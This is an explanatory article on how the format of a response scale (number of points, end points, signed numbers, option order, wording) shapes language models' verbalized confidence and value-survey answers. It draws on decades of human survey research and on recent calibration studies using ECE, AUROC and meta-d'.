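# How question and scale format shape language models' stated confidence and values

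## What is being asked when a model is asked for a number or a level of agreement?

To find out how sure a large language model is of an answer, or where it stands on a moral or political question, researchers usually ask it and specify the form of the reply, such as a probability, a score from 0 to 10, one of five degrees of agreement, or a ranking of several values. The set of permitted replies, with its numbers, labels and end points, is called the response scale. Changing the scale or the wording around it can change the answer even when the content of the question stays the same. Survey researchers have long known about these format effects in people, but work on models has paid them less attention. Dai and Wang (2026) note in *Beyond 0–100* that studies of model confidence have mostly treated the scale, typically 0 to 100, as neutral. Format effects matter because developers use stated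 confidence to decide when a system should abstain from answering, and people use answers to value questionnaires to support claims about a model's politics or culture.

### Tokens and temperature

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. A token averages about 3.5 English characters for Claude models, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. At each step the network computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives an example with only four candidates for the next word after "So long and thanks for": "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A program that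 always picks the most likely token writes "all" every time, while one that samples from these probabilities writes "the" about a third of the time.

Temperature controls how random the sampling is. The program divides every logit by the temperature before applying softmax, so a low temperature exaggerates the differences between tokens and a high one reduces them. In the textbook example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" to 0.59, and 0.1 raises it to 0.95, while 10 makes the four words almost equally likely. Temperature 0 conventionally means taking the most likely token each time, though Anthropic warns that identical inputs may still produce different outputs.

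When a model writes "Confidence: 85", it generates the 85 by this same procedure, which has no separate mechanism for reporting certainty. The written score is called verbalized confidence. A researcher with access to the probabilities can instead measure token confidence, which is the probability the model gave to the tokens of the answer itself.

### Kinds of report

To give a verbalized confidence score, the model first answers a question and then rates how confident it is in its answer. Dai and Wang ask for a whole number from 0 to 100 and tell the model that 0 means no confidence and 100 means complete certainty. A Likert item is a statement, such as "The state should own the railways", with an ordered set of response categories, usually from strong disagreement to strong agreement. In a value ranking, the model puts values such as honesty, loyalty and freedom in order, either all at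 once or by choosing between two at a time. The ranking shows which value the model puts first but not how strongly it prefers that value to the others.

Confidence, unlike the other reports, is about another answer. When that answer can be marked right or wrong, a researcher can check whether the model was right as often as its confidence implied. A model's opinion on who should own the railways can't be checked this way, because the question has no answer key.

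### From judgment to answer

Suppose a judgment does lie behind the report, and after reading the question the model is in a state that amounts to being 83% sure. The researcher observes only the reply, which comes from a response function that turns judgments into replies the format permits.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, give this picture a precise form for matters that are either true or false. A latent variable z, between 0 and 1, stands for the degree of belief. Each question format j has its own function F_j, and the answer a_j is a random draw from the distribution F_j(z). Given z, the draws are independent of one another, so z has to carry everything that the answers to different formats have in common. If the format asks for a probability, the distribution has z as its mean, and a precision parameter fixes how tightly the written numbers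 cluster around it. If the format asks for a yes or a no, then

logit Pr(yes | z) = α_j + β_j · logit(z), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The model is equally likely to answer yes or no when logit(z) = −α_j/β_j, and β_j determines how sharply its answer switches around that point. If α = −2.2 and β = 2, the switch occurs at a belief of 0.75. A model with a belief of 0.83 then answers yes 73% of the time and no 27% of the time. With β = 10 and the same switching point, it answers yes 99% of the time. So a model could write "83%" in reply to one prompt and "no" in reply to another without any change in z.

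Smolin and Wilder require that a stronger belief never make a yes less likely. Some restriction like this is necessary, because a single real number can encode any behaviour if the functions can be arbitrarily complicated. The same approach works for values. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) describes a respondent's choice between two options as a noisy version of an unobserved preference; as the noise shrinks to zero, the choice reveals the preference. Whether language models have anything stable corresponding to z is an empirical question, which a later section discusses.

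On this picture, a new format can change the report in three ways. It can change the task answer, for example from option C to option B, so that the confidence refers to a different answer. It can leave the answer unchanged but alter the model's judgment about it. *CALIBER* (2026), a study of confidence before and after reasoning, points out that the position of the confidence request determines what information the estimate can draw on. Finally, the format can leave both the answer and the judgment unchanged and alter only how the judgment is mapped onto the scale.

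Dai and Wang ran the same questions with confidence scales from 0–5 up to 0–100 and found that task accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in each of six models. The scale therefore probably had little effect on the models' ability to solve the tasks. Individual answers may still have changed, since gains on some questions can offset losses on others.

### Putting different scales on one footing

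A 4 out of 5 and a 17 out of 20 need a common unit. If a scale runs from l to u and the model reports c, the normalized score is

ĉ = (c − l) / (u − l),

which runs from 0 to 1. Take a judgment of exactly 0.83 and a model that always gives the nearest permitted reply. The verbal scale below has the categories "very unlikely", "unlikely", "even chance", "likely" and "very likely", numbered 1 to 5.

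| Response scale | Points | Exact position of 0.83 | Reply | Normalized score | Rounding error | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 6 | 4.15 | 4 | 0.80 | −0.03 | 0.10 |
| 0–20 | 21 | 16.6 | 17 | 0.85 | +0.02 | 0.025 |
| 0–100 | 101 | 83 | 83 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.005 |
| Five verbal categories | 5 | 4.32 | "likely" | 0.75 | −0.08 | 0.125 |

A scale's granularity is its number of points, and the largest possible rounding error is half the distance between neighbouring points. If a model gives the same judgment on a 0–20 scale and a 0–100 scale, rounding can separate the two normalized scores by at most 0.03, so a wider gap needs some other explanation.

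The score in the verbal row depends on how the researcher assigns numbers to the categories. A researcher could equally well divide the range from 0 to 1 into five equal parts and score each category at its midpoint. The same judgment of 0.83 would then fall in the top part, so the reply would be "very likely" and the score would be 0.90, which is 0.15 higher than the score in that row.

Normalization also assumes that the model has understood the end points. Dai and Wang attach the same verbal labels to the ends of every scale, so 60 on a scale from 60 to 100 should mean what 0 means on the usual one. A reply of 80 is normalized to 0.5, even if the model meant "eighty percent." "No confidence at all" is also not obviously a probability of zero, since a blind guess on a question with four options is right one time in four. The standard measures of calibration nonetheless treat the normalized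 score as a probability.

### Calibration and discrimination

Stated confidence is well calibrated if it matches the share of answers that are correct, so that of all answers given with a confidence of 0.8, 80% are right. The usual summary is expected calibration error, or ECE. The researcher sorts N answers into B bins by confidence, commonly ten bins of equal width, and computes

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|,

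where n_b is the number of answers in bin b, acc(b) the share of them that are correct and conf(b) their mean confidence. Zero is perfect.

Discrimination is a different property, namely how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. Its usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) explains it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Ties count as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than random ordering, and 1 is perfect.

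Here are ten invented answers, seven right and three wrong, with two sets of confidence reports.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | right | right | right | right | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Reports A | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Reports B | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

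Reports A all fall in one bin, with a mean confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.70, so their ECE is 0. But all 21 pairs of a right and a wrong answer are tied, so their AUROC is 0.5. Reports B also share one bin, with a mean confidence of 0.953 and the same accuracy, so their ECE is 0.253. They order 20 of the 21 pairs correctly (all but answers 7 and 8), for an AUROC of 0.95. Reports B are far too confident, but they are more useful for finding mistakes. A user who rechecked the three answers with the lowest scores would catch two of the three errors, while the identical scores in reports A wouldn't help the user choose which answers to recheck.

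This also happens with real models, not just in invented tables. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with a reward for accurate confidence. ECE fell during training, but AUROC did not rise. The model had mostly shifted its reports among a few frequently used values until its average confidence matched its accuracy. Another weakness of ECE is that it depends on how the researcher draws the bins. For one set of reports by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on a multiple-choice knowledge test, Dai and Wang got an ECE of 0.082 with bins of equal width and 0.051 with bins holding equal numbers of answers.

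AUROC and ECE also help to locate a format effect. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so stretching or squeezing the scale without changing that order leaves AUROC the same but can change ECE a great deal. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), four models stated their confidence in verbal classes, which the researchers scored at the class midpoints, and ECE was between 0.16 and 0.27. Refitting the link between scores and accuracy on separate data reduced it to between 0.005 and 0.032. The models' AUROC was barely above chance, between 0.53 and 0.60, and this kind of refitting could not have improved it. A researcher with an answer key can therefore correct for a format that only distorts the mapping, but can't recover the distinctions lost when a format gives the same score to answers the model could have told apart. Questions about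 attitudes and values have no answer key, so even a distorted mapping can't be corrected this way.

### Random variation and systematic effects

A model that samples its tokens can answer the same prompt differently each time, so one answer on each of two scales can't show that the scale changed the answer. The researcher has to run each version several times and check whether answers differ more between versions than between repeats of the same version.

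When a model is asked the same question repeatedly, how much its answers vary depends on the model and the question. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) reports three forecasts from the same input for each of 6,075 survey responses. About 96% of the variance was between survey responses, and little was between repeated calls. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), models answered as each of 340 survey respondents ten times. Agreement between runs, measured by a reliability coefficient where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.60 for GPT-5.4-mini on one item and 0.98 for Gemini 3 Flash on another.

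Averaging repeated answers reduces this kind of variation but not a systematic effect. Suppose repeated answers have a standard deviation of 0.05 and a particular scale raises all of them by 0.08. The mean of 100 answers has a standard error of only 0.005, but it is still 0.08 too high. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) includes this in a general account of error, in which the variance due to prompt wording shrinks as researchers add wordings but not as they add repeats. Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't help either, because it gives one answer even where the model spread its probability over several, which hides the uncertainty without reducing it.

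Rewording a prompt can have a large effect or almost none. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) compares wordings of an instruction with the same meaning. Restructuring the clauses shifted the model's annotations by 8 to 28 percentage points relative to the other wordings, well beyond the run-to-run variation. Substituting synonyms shifted them by a statistically negligible 3 points. In Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark, prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance, and the choice of grading model for 43.8%. However, Messing's prompt variants all use the same answer format. Changing the response scale may change what the question measures, so Messing treats it as a separate design choice and does not average it in with the wordings.

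In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) gave ten value-survey questions to twelve models. They added the spread in a model's answers across repeated runs to the spread across 30 prompt wordings, then divided the sum by the spread between models. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 usable pairs of model and question, which means that the noise in one model's answers was larger than the typical difference between models. This count is probably somewhat high, because independent sources of noise combine by their squares and simple addition overstates the total by up to 41%. However, the researchers could not measure the run-to-run spread of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and entered it as zero, which understates that model's noise.

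A low ratio is also ambiguous. When asked how justifiable homosexuality is on a scale from 1 to 10, four of the twelve models answered 10 every time. Nguyen and Ahmad count such answers as reliable but caution that reliability is only a precondition for validity. Either a fixed default or a firm conviction would produce the same answers.

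## How do scales and wording change the answers people give?

Survey researchers have studied format effects in people since at least the 1940s, mostly with split-ballot experiments. They write two versions of a question, randomly assign each respondent one version, and compare the answers. Because assignment is random, the wording or scale is the likely cause of any difference between the groups that is too large to explain by chance.

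Researchers commonly divide answering a question into four steps. A respondent works out what the question means, recalls relevant information, combines it into a judgment, and maps the judgment onto one of the permitted answers. Someone asked how much television they watch has to decide whether a set left on in the background counts, think back over recent evenings, estimate a typical day, and find the box that contains the estimate. The response functions in Smolin and Wilder's model describe only the mapping step, where the format can change the answer without changing the judgment. But people often see the permitted answers before they have finished thinking, so the format can affect the earlier steps too.

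### Signed numbers and colours

In July 1988 the Allensbach Institute, a German polling organisation, asked 1,032 West German adults how successful they had been in life. They answered on a ladder with eleven rungs, from "not at all successful" at the bottom to "extremely successful" at the top. The rungs were numbered from 0 to 10 for some people and from −5 to +5 for others. Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues report in *Rating Scales* (1991) that 34% of people with the 0 to 10 ladder placed themselves on the bottom six rungs, compared with 13% of those with the −5 to +5 ladder. The mean normalized scores were 0.64 and 0.73, respectively.

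They attribute the effect to the understanding step. "Not at all successful" suggests an absence of success when it appears next to a 0, but failure when it appears next to a −5. A person who has done all right without any particular triumph belongs fairly low on a scale of success, but in the middle or higher on a scale from failure to success. Alternatively, people may understand both scales the same way but not want to give themselves a negative number, which would put the effect in the mapping step.

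To separate the two explanations, Schwarz and colleagues asked 101 students to rate either their own success and childhood happiness or their parents'. The signed scale raised both kinds of rating by a similar amount, although vanity should matter less when people rate someone else. Each of the eight conditions had only about 13 students, so a moderate difference could have gone undetected. The researchers then showed 22 other students a stranger's answer to a question about satisfaction with health. The students guessed that a man who had ticked −4 had visited the doctor 2.2 times in the past month, compared with 1.0 times for a man who had ticked the equivalent 1 on the 0–10 scale. These students had no image of their own to protect, so the result supports the explanation from meaning, though the sample was small. *The Numeric Values of Rating Scales* reports the same effect in ratings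 of six politicians, both by mail and by telephone, so the effect doesn't depend on seeing the scale drawn as a ladder.

The effect of a scale's numbering depends on the question. Bottoni and Aizpurua (2025), in *Between two minds*, analysed an experiment in which 3,345 people in Hungary, Portugal and Great Britain rated the effects of climate change from "extremely negative" to "extremely positive". Answers were lower on a signed scale, which runs from negative to positive numbers, than on a 0–10 scale. When asked about people in the world as a whole, 82% chose a point below the middle of the signed scale, compared with 71% on the 0–10 scale. All five questions showed a shift in the same direction, with differences in the mean of 0.4 to 0.7 points. Bottoni and Aizpurua had predicted the opposite shift. They suggest, after the fact, that minus signs encourage people to show how serious they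 think an emotive subject is.

A simpler explanation may cover both results, which is that a 0 in the middle of a scale marks the border between good and bad more clearly than a 5 does. People who have done all right in life would then move above the border, and people who expect climate change to do harm would move below it. This fits with another result from the climate experiment, where respondents chose the midpoint less often when its number was 0. An older experiment that Bottoni and Aizpurua review fits less well. Respondents rated how entertaining television adverts are compared with the programmes, and negative numbers at the low end moved the answers up, though presumably most people prefer the programmes. Whatever the explanation, no fixed correction will convert answers on one of these scales into answers on the other.

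Respondents also react to features of a scale that mean even less, such as its colours. In two web survey experiments, Tourangeau, Couper and Conrad (2007), in *Color, Labels, and Interpretive Heuristics for Response Scales*, gave the two ends of the scale either shades of one colour or two different colours. With two colours, answers moved toward the high end, apparently because the low end looked more extreme. Negative numbers produced a larger shift in the same direction. Colour made no difference when every point had a verbal label. *Words, numbers, and visual heuristics in web surveys* supports the idea that respondents rely first on words, then on numbers, then on visual features. In that study too, the spacing of the options and the numbers and colours at the ends affected answers only when some points had no label.

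### The options as a source of information

The clearest demonstration that a scale can change the judgment itself comes from *Response scales*, in which Schwarz, Hippler and colleagues (1985) asked 132 adults how long they watched television each day. Some answered on a low scale, which ran in half-hour steps from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", and others on a high scale, which ran from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a half hours". If the scale had no effect, the share reporting more than two and a half hours should be the same in both groups. It was 16.2% on the low scale and 37.5% on the high one. The sample was small, and a 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 7 to 36 percentage points.

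In *Response Alternatives*, Schwarz and Hippler (1990) attribute the result to how people remember ordinary activities. Respondents don't remember each evening of television separately, so they have to estimate how much they watch. They assume that the researcher knows roughly how much people watch and has put the typical amount near the middle of the scale, and they estimate their own viewing from there. This explanation implies that the effect should be stronger the less people know about the behaviour. It was stronger when respondents reported on someone else's behaviour, and it disappeared when they could look through a programme guide first.

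Where people ticked the scale also affected their later answers. People given the low scale had ticked near the top of it, and they later rated television as more important in their leisure time than people given the high scale did. Experienced physicians made the same inference when reading patients' answers. They were more likely to think a symptom serious if the patient had reported it "twice a week" on a low-frequency scale than on a high-frequency one.

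The range of frequencies offered can also change what respondents take the question to mean. Schwarz and Hippler describe an experiment that asked people how often they felt "really annoyed". Those given a scale of low frequencies later gave more extreme examples of annoyance than those given higher frequencies, as if they thought the question was about rare and serious incidents. The two groups had in effect answered different questions, so rescaling their answers to run from 0 to 1 would not make them comparable.

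Researchers sometimes ask whether people have thought enough about an issue to have an opinion, and put the actual question only to those who say yes. The stronger the wording of this filter, the more people say no, apparently because the wording leads them to expect difficult questions. In one of Schwarz and Hippler's experiments, everyone who had reported having no opinion then gave one when the interviewer asked the general question anyway. The list of options matters most at the recall step. It reminds people of answers they would not otherwise have thought of, while an opinion missing from the list rarely appears in the results, even if the list includes "other".

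### How many points people can use

A coarse scale loses information when respondents convert their judgments into answers. If judgments are spread evenly along a range and respondents divide it into k equal parts, the correlation between judgment and answer is √(1 − 1/k²). That is 0.87 for two categories, 0.97 for four and 0.99 for seven, so extra points soon add little, even when respondents use them perfectly.

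Lozano and colleagues (2008), in *Effect of the Number of Response Categories on the Reliability and Validity*, simulated responses to 30 items for samples of 50 to 500 cases and divided the responses into two to nine categories. Reliability and validity improved with more categories, but hardly at all beyond seven, and Lozano and colleagues put the optimum between four and seven. The simulation didn't account for the confusion a long scale might cause real respondents.

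Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, asked 149 people, most of them students at Leicester, to rate a shop or restaurant they had visited. Each person rated the same five aspects of the service eleven times, once on each scale from 2 to 11 points and once on a 101-point scale. Most repeated the exercise one to three weeks later. Preston and Colman measured retest reliability as the correlation between the ratings on the two occasions, and validity as the correlation with a separate rating of overall quality.

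| Points | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retest reliability | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Validity | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

The differences in validity were not statistically significant. The drop in reliability from the nine-point scale to the 101-point scale was significant, but it is hard to interpret because people circled a printed number on the shorter scales and wrote one down on the 101-point scale. Preston and Colman prefer scales with seven, nine or ten points, partly because respondents liked them. Respondents also rated how adequately each scale let them express their feelings. They gave the two-point scale 18 out of 100 and the 101-point scale 79, but found the 101-point scale the slowest to use.

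Adding response options can make people's answers more consistent without making them more accurate. Maydeu-Olivares, Kramp and colleagues (2009) gave people two personality questionnaires with different numbers of response options. More options made answers to related items more consistent, but did not strengthen their correlation with other measures of the same traits. People may carry a habit, such as avoiding the ends of the scale, from one item to the next, and a scale with more points also records that habit more precisely.

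### Agreeing with statements

With Likert items, some respondents tend to agree with a statement whatever it says. Survey researchers call this acquiescence and look for it by asking about both a statement and its opposite. If 55% of a sample agree that the state should own the railways and 60% agree that it should not, at least 15% have agreed with both. One explanation is that people first think of reasons why a statement might be true, and some stop before they think of reasons why it might be false. That would place the bias in recall and judgment. Another explanation is politeness, which would place it in the mapping step.

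An item-specific question asks about something directly and offers answers that describe it. For example, respondents rate their health from very bad to very good instead of agreeing or disagreeing with the statement "My health is good". This also makes it easier to map a judgment onto an answer. In the agree/disagree format, a respondent who disagrees with "My health is fair" may be in excellent health or very ill, and the answer doesn't show which.

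*Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options* (Saris, Revilla and colleagues, 2010) found that answers to agree/disagree questions follow what the researcher wants to measure less closely than answers to comparable item-specific questions. The American National Election Study had adopted the item-specific form by 2015, according to *Much ado about acquiescence* (Lelkes and Weiss, 2015). Many of the questionnaires that researchers give to language models still use agreement scales.

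### The order of the options

In 1984 the General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults, included an experiment on the order of answer options. Interviewers handed people a card listing thirteen qualities and asked which three were most desirable in a child. About two thirds of the 1,351 respondents in the analysis saw the qualities in the standard order, and the rest saw them in reverse.

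| Quality | Position, standard order | Among top three, standard | Among top three, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has good manners | 1 | 26.4% | 10.1% |
| Is honest | 3 | 65.7% | 48.4% |
| Has good sense and sound judgment | 5 | 38.6% | 40.8% |
| Is considerate of others | 11 | 24.9% | 39.5% |
| Is a good student | 13 | 6.5% | 16.4% |

People chose qualities more often when they appeared near the top of the card, which is called a primacy effect. Good manners ranked fifth in popularity in one order and eleventh in the other. In the same interviews, people also named the three least important qualities. The order made almost no difference to those answers, perhaps because people had read the whole list by then.

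The usual explanation is satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling on an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. Several of the thirteen qualities would be acceptable answers, so a respondent who wants to finish can take the first three that seem right. If respondents do this, the order should have a larger effect on people who find the task harder. This was generally true, as the order had a larger effect on respondents with no education beyond high school and low scores on a vocabulary test than on those with some college and high scores. The assignment to the two orders was not fully random, since the group with the standard order was somewhat better educated, but this probably made the overall effect look smaller than it was.

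Reversing the order changed how many people chose each quality more than it changed how the answers related to each other. In both orders, the rankings reflected one underlying dimension, from valuing obedience and good manners to valuing judgment and curiosity, and each quality was related to it in the same way. The dimension's correlation with income was less stable, at −0.27 in one order and −0.46 in the other, though the difference was just short of statistically significant. A survey can therefore misstate how many people put honesty first and still show correctly which values go together.

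When an interviewer reads the options aloud, people tend to favour the last ones instead. Schwarz and Hippler doubt that memory is the main cause of order effects. People answer immediately, when the last items should be easiest to recall, yet long lists usually favour the first. Order effects also occur with only two or three options, which are easy to remember. Building on work by Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin, they propose that order effects depend on how much thought people give each option. People reading a card think most about the options at the top, while listeners have the most time to think about the last ones. Extra thought makes people more likely to choose an option they find plausible and less likely to choose one they don't. Listing a liberal proposal early could therefore help it among liberals and hurt it among conservatives, and a sample containing both might show no order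 effect. Their evidence comes mostly from reanalysing old German polls that asked different questions in different ways, so they call for more carefully controlled experiments. Order effects are rare when the options form an obvious sequence, such as excellent to poor.

An option can also change how people judge the options around it. When rice headed a list of foods, more Germans picked out noodles and potatoes as typically German. In a similar experiment, people rated various drinks as more typically German after estimating how many Germans drink vodka than after estimating how many drink beer. Estimating the calories in the two drinks had no such effect, so the effect depended on people first judging vodka on the same quality they later rated.

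### Rounding and the meaning of 50

Survey questions that ask for the percent chance of an event come closest to asking a model for its confidence. People use few of the 101 possible answers. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2022) show in *Tail and center rounding of probabilistic expectations* that answers in the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans, cluster at multiples of 5 and 10. In *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys*, Manski and Molinari (2010) use the pattern of a person's answers across many questions to estimate how coarsely that person rounds. If someone answers every question with 0, 50 or 100, choosing the nearest of the three, their 50 could mean anything from 25 to 75. A 50 more likely means 45 to 55 if the person also uses 30 and 80.

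Giustinelli and colleagues found that each person's rounding habits were fairly stable between 2002 and 2014. About half of the respondents gave more precise answers near 0 and 100 than in the middle of the scale, and only about 5% did the opposite. So for many people, an answer of 3 is more exact than an answer of 50. Among the numbers ending in 5, people favoured 25 and 75, which suggests they sometimes think in quarters.

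People who answer 50 percent may mean that they have no idea, and a researcher who reads the number literally will credit them with a belief they don't hold. *Nonresponse and Focal Point Answers to Subjective Probability Questions* uses a statistical model to separate such answers from rounded ones in the same American survey. On three of the four questions, rounding could explain almost all of the 50s. The distinction isn't sharp, though, because a person whose rounded 50 could stand for anything from 25 to 75 is also very unsure.

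### Two explanations and a tireless respondent

This research relies on two general explanations. Schwarz and Hippler treat a survey as a conversation. In conversation, people assume that what a speaker says is relevant. Respondents assume the same of a questionnaire, so they take the numbers and the range of options as evidence of what the researcher means and what is normal. The other explanation, satisficing, is that answering well takes effort and people limit how much they put in.

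Education offers a rough way to tell the two accounts apart. In the American experiment on order, the effect was larger among less educated people, as satisficing predicts. In the climate experiment, education made almost no difference to the effect of signed numbers. The average shift was 0.6 points, and Bottoni and Aizpurua's estimates imply that it differed by less than 0.1 points between people with eight and sixteen years of schooling. So the two accounts probably explain different effects.

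Suppose a respondent never tires and reads a long list as easily as a short one. If people respond to signed numbers and frequency ranges because they treat them as information, this respondent should too, and a careful reader may do so more than a careless one. The effect should shrink only if the questioner explains what each point means or the respondent already knows the answer, like the viewers with the programme guide. Satisficing predicts that this respondent should show no primacy and none of the acquiescence that comes from stopping early. It also predicts that longer lists and later questions should make no difference.

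The reason for rounding is harder to identify. Rounding saves effort, but people can also say "about 70" to show that an estimate is rough, and even a very patient respondent might want to do that. People give finer answers near 0 and 100, which laziness alone doesn't seem to explain, since it would lead them to round equally across the scale. The difference between a 1% and a 3% risk often matters more than the difference between 49% and 51%, and people seem to answer more carefully when the difference matters more.

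A language model is like a tireless respondent in some ways, but it learned from text by people who did tire. It could favour the first option or agree too readily because such answers are common in that text, although they save it no effort. A primacy effect in a model is therefore weak evidence of satisficing. The usual remedies for satisficing in people, such as a shorter list or an appeal to concentrate, may not work on a model, or may work for different reasons.

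## How do the number of points and the end points of a scale change stated confidence?

Models use only a small part of the confidence scales they are given. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, asked five models for a confidence between 0 and 100%. Most replies were multiples of 5 between 80 and 100, and the models were right much less often than that. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, were more optimistic after asking for a probability from 0.0 to 1.0. The calibration error of these stated probabilities was often about half that of probabilities estimated by sampling each model's answers repeatedly. When Yang, Tsai and Yamada (2024), in *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs*, ran both prompts on the same questions, Tian and colleagues' prompt gave better calibration, particularly with large models. The difference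 in prompts therefore explains at least part of the disagreement. Yang and colleagues also compared percentages, decimals, letters and words, but these scales differ in notation as well as in number of points, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of points.

Dai and Wang changed only the numbers on the confidence scale and kept the same verbal labels at its ends. One set of scales varied the number of points, another raised the lower end from 0 to 20, 40 or 60, and a third used irregular end points such as 73 or 38. They gave six main models 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU (a test of knowledge in 57 subjects), 1,319 math problems from GSM8K, and 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions from TruthfulQA. Each model answered each question once per scale at temperature 0.

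### Few values out of 101

On the usual 0–100 scale, each model gave most of its replies as one of three numbers.

| Model | Commonest reply | Share of replies | Right when giving it | Share of three commonest | Points used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85% | 85.3% | 21 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 79% | 78.2% | 28 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 83% | 88.6% | 19 |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 76% | 81.5% | 24 |
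| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 79% | 92.1% | 17 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 71% | 90.3% | 15 |

All six models were overconfident when they gave their most frequent confidence number, by between 10 and 29 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on more than two thirds of the questions and was wrong on about a fifth of those. Its accuracy on all questions was 76% or 78%, depending on the table in Dai and Wang, so its answers with a confidence of 100 were hardly more likely to be right than its answers overall.

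### Meta-d' and the efficiency ratio

Dai and Wang compared scales using meta-d', a measure of discrimination. It comes from signal detection theory, a set of methods psychologists use to study how well people detect faint signals.

Suppose a model has to judge whether statements are true or false. It calls 84% of the true statements true, and 16% of the false ones. Its sensitivity at the task is

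d' = z(0.84) − z(0.16) ≈ 1 − (−1) = 2,

where z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the centre. Guessing gives a d' of 0. The theory assumes that each statement gives the model some amount of evidence, and that the amounts for true and false statements follow two normal curves of equal width. The distance between the centres of the curves is d'.

The model also reports whether its confidence is high or low. Let H be the share of its right answers that get high confidence, and F the share of its wrong answers that do. An ideal observer bases its confidence on the same evidence as its answer, and reports high confidence when the evidence is far from the point where the answer would switch. If d' is 2 and "far" means at least one standard deviation, H is 59% and F is 14%. Suppose the real model has the same H, but an F of 24%. An ideal observer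 would produce this pattern if its d' were only 1.5. The model's meta-d' is therefore 1.5, and its efficiency ratio is

meta-d' / d' = 1.5 / 2 = 0.75.

A ratio of 1 means that the confidence reports reflect all the evidence behind the answers. A ratio below 1 means that some of that evidence is missing from the reports. A ratio above 1 means that confidence carries more information than expected, according to *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026). Dividing by d' is meant to adjust for the difficulty of the test, because right answers are easier to tell from wrong ones on an easy test.

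Numerical confidence has more than two levels, so Dai and Wang first split it into two. They count a reply as high confidence if its normalized score is above 0.9, or above 0.95 in an alternative analysis. They don't state in their tables which cutoff produced the figures.

### Coarser and finer scales

The efficiency ratio was highest on the 0–20 scale for every model, and lowest on the 0–5 scale.

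| Efficiency ratio | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–20 | 0–50 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Mean calibration error (ECE) | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.13 |

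Switching from a 0–100 scale to a 0–20 scale produced a gain of between 0.03 and 0.07, which was statistically significant in all six models by Dai and Wang's tests. For GPT-5.2, meta-d' itself rose by 0.08 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.14). The gain on MMLU stayed the same to two decimal places when they raised the temperature to 0.3 or 1 for GPT-5.2 and LLaMA-4-Maverick, when they asked GPT-5.2 to act as a calibrated forecaster, and when they reversed the scale so that the lowest number meant certainty.

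Some loss is to be expected on the coarsest scale, 0–5, because the models' replies cluster near the top. Six points would be nearly enough if their judgments were spread evenly from 0 to 1, but the middle 90% of GPT-5.2's replies on the 0–100 scale cover only about 12 points. On the 0–5 scale, it can therefore express nearly all of its judgments only as a 4 or a 5.

The poorer result on the finest scale is more surprising, because a respondent who used every point correctly could not lose information by having more points. The loss would have to come from how models choose numbers. Dai and Wang suggest that models tend to pick common number tokens such as 90, 95 and 100.

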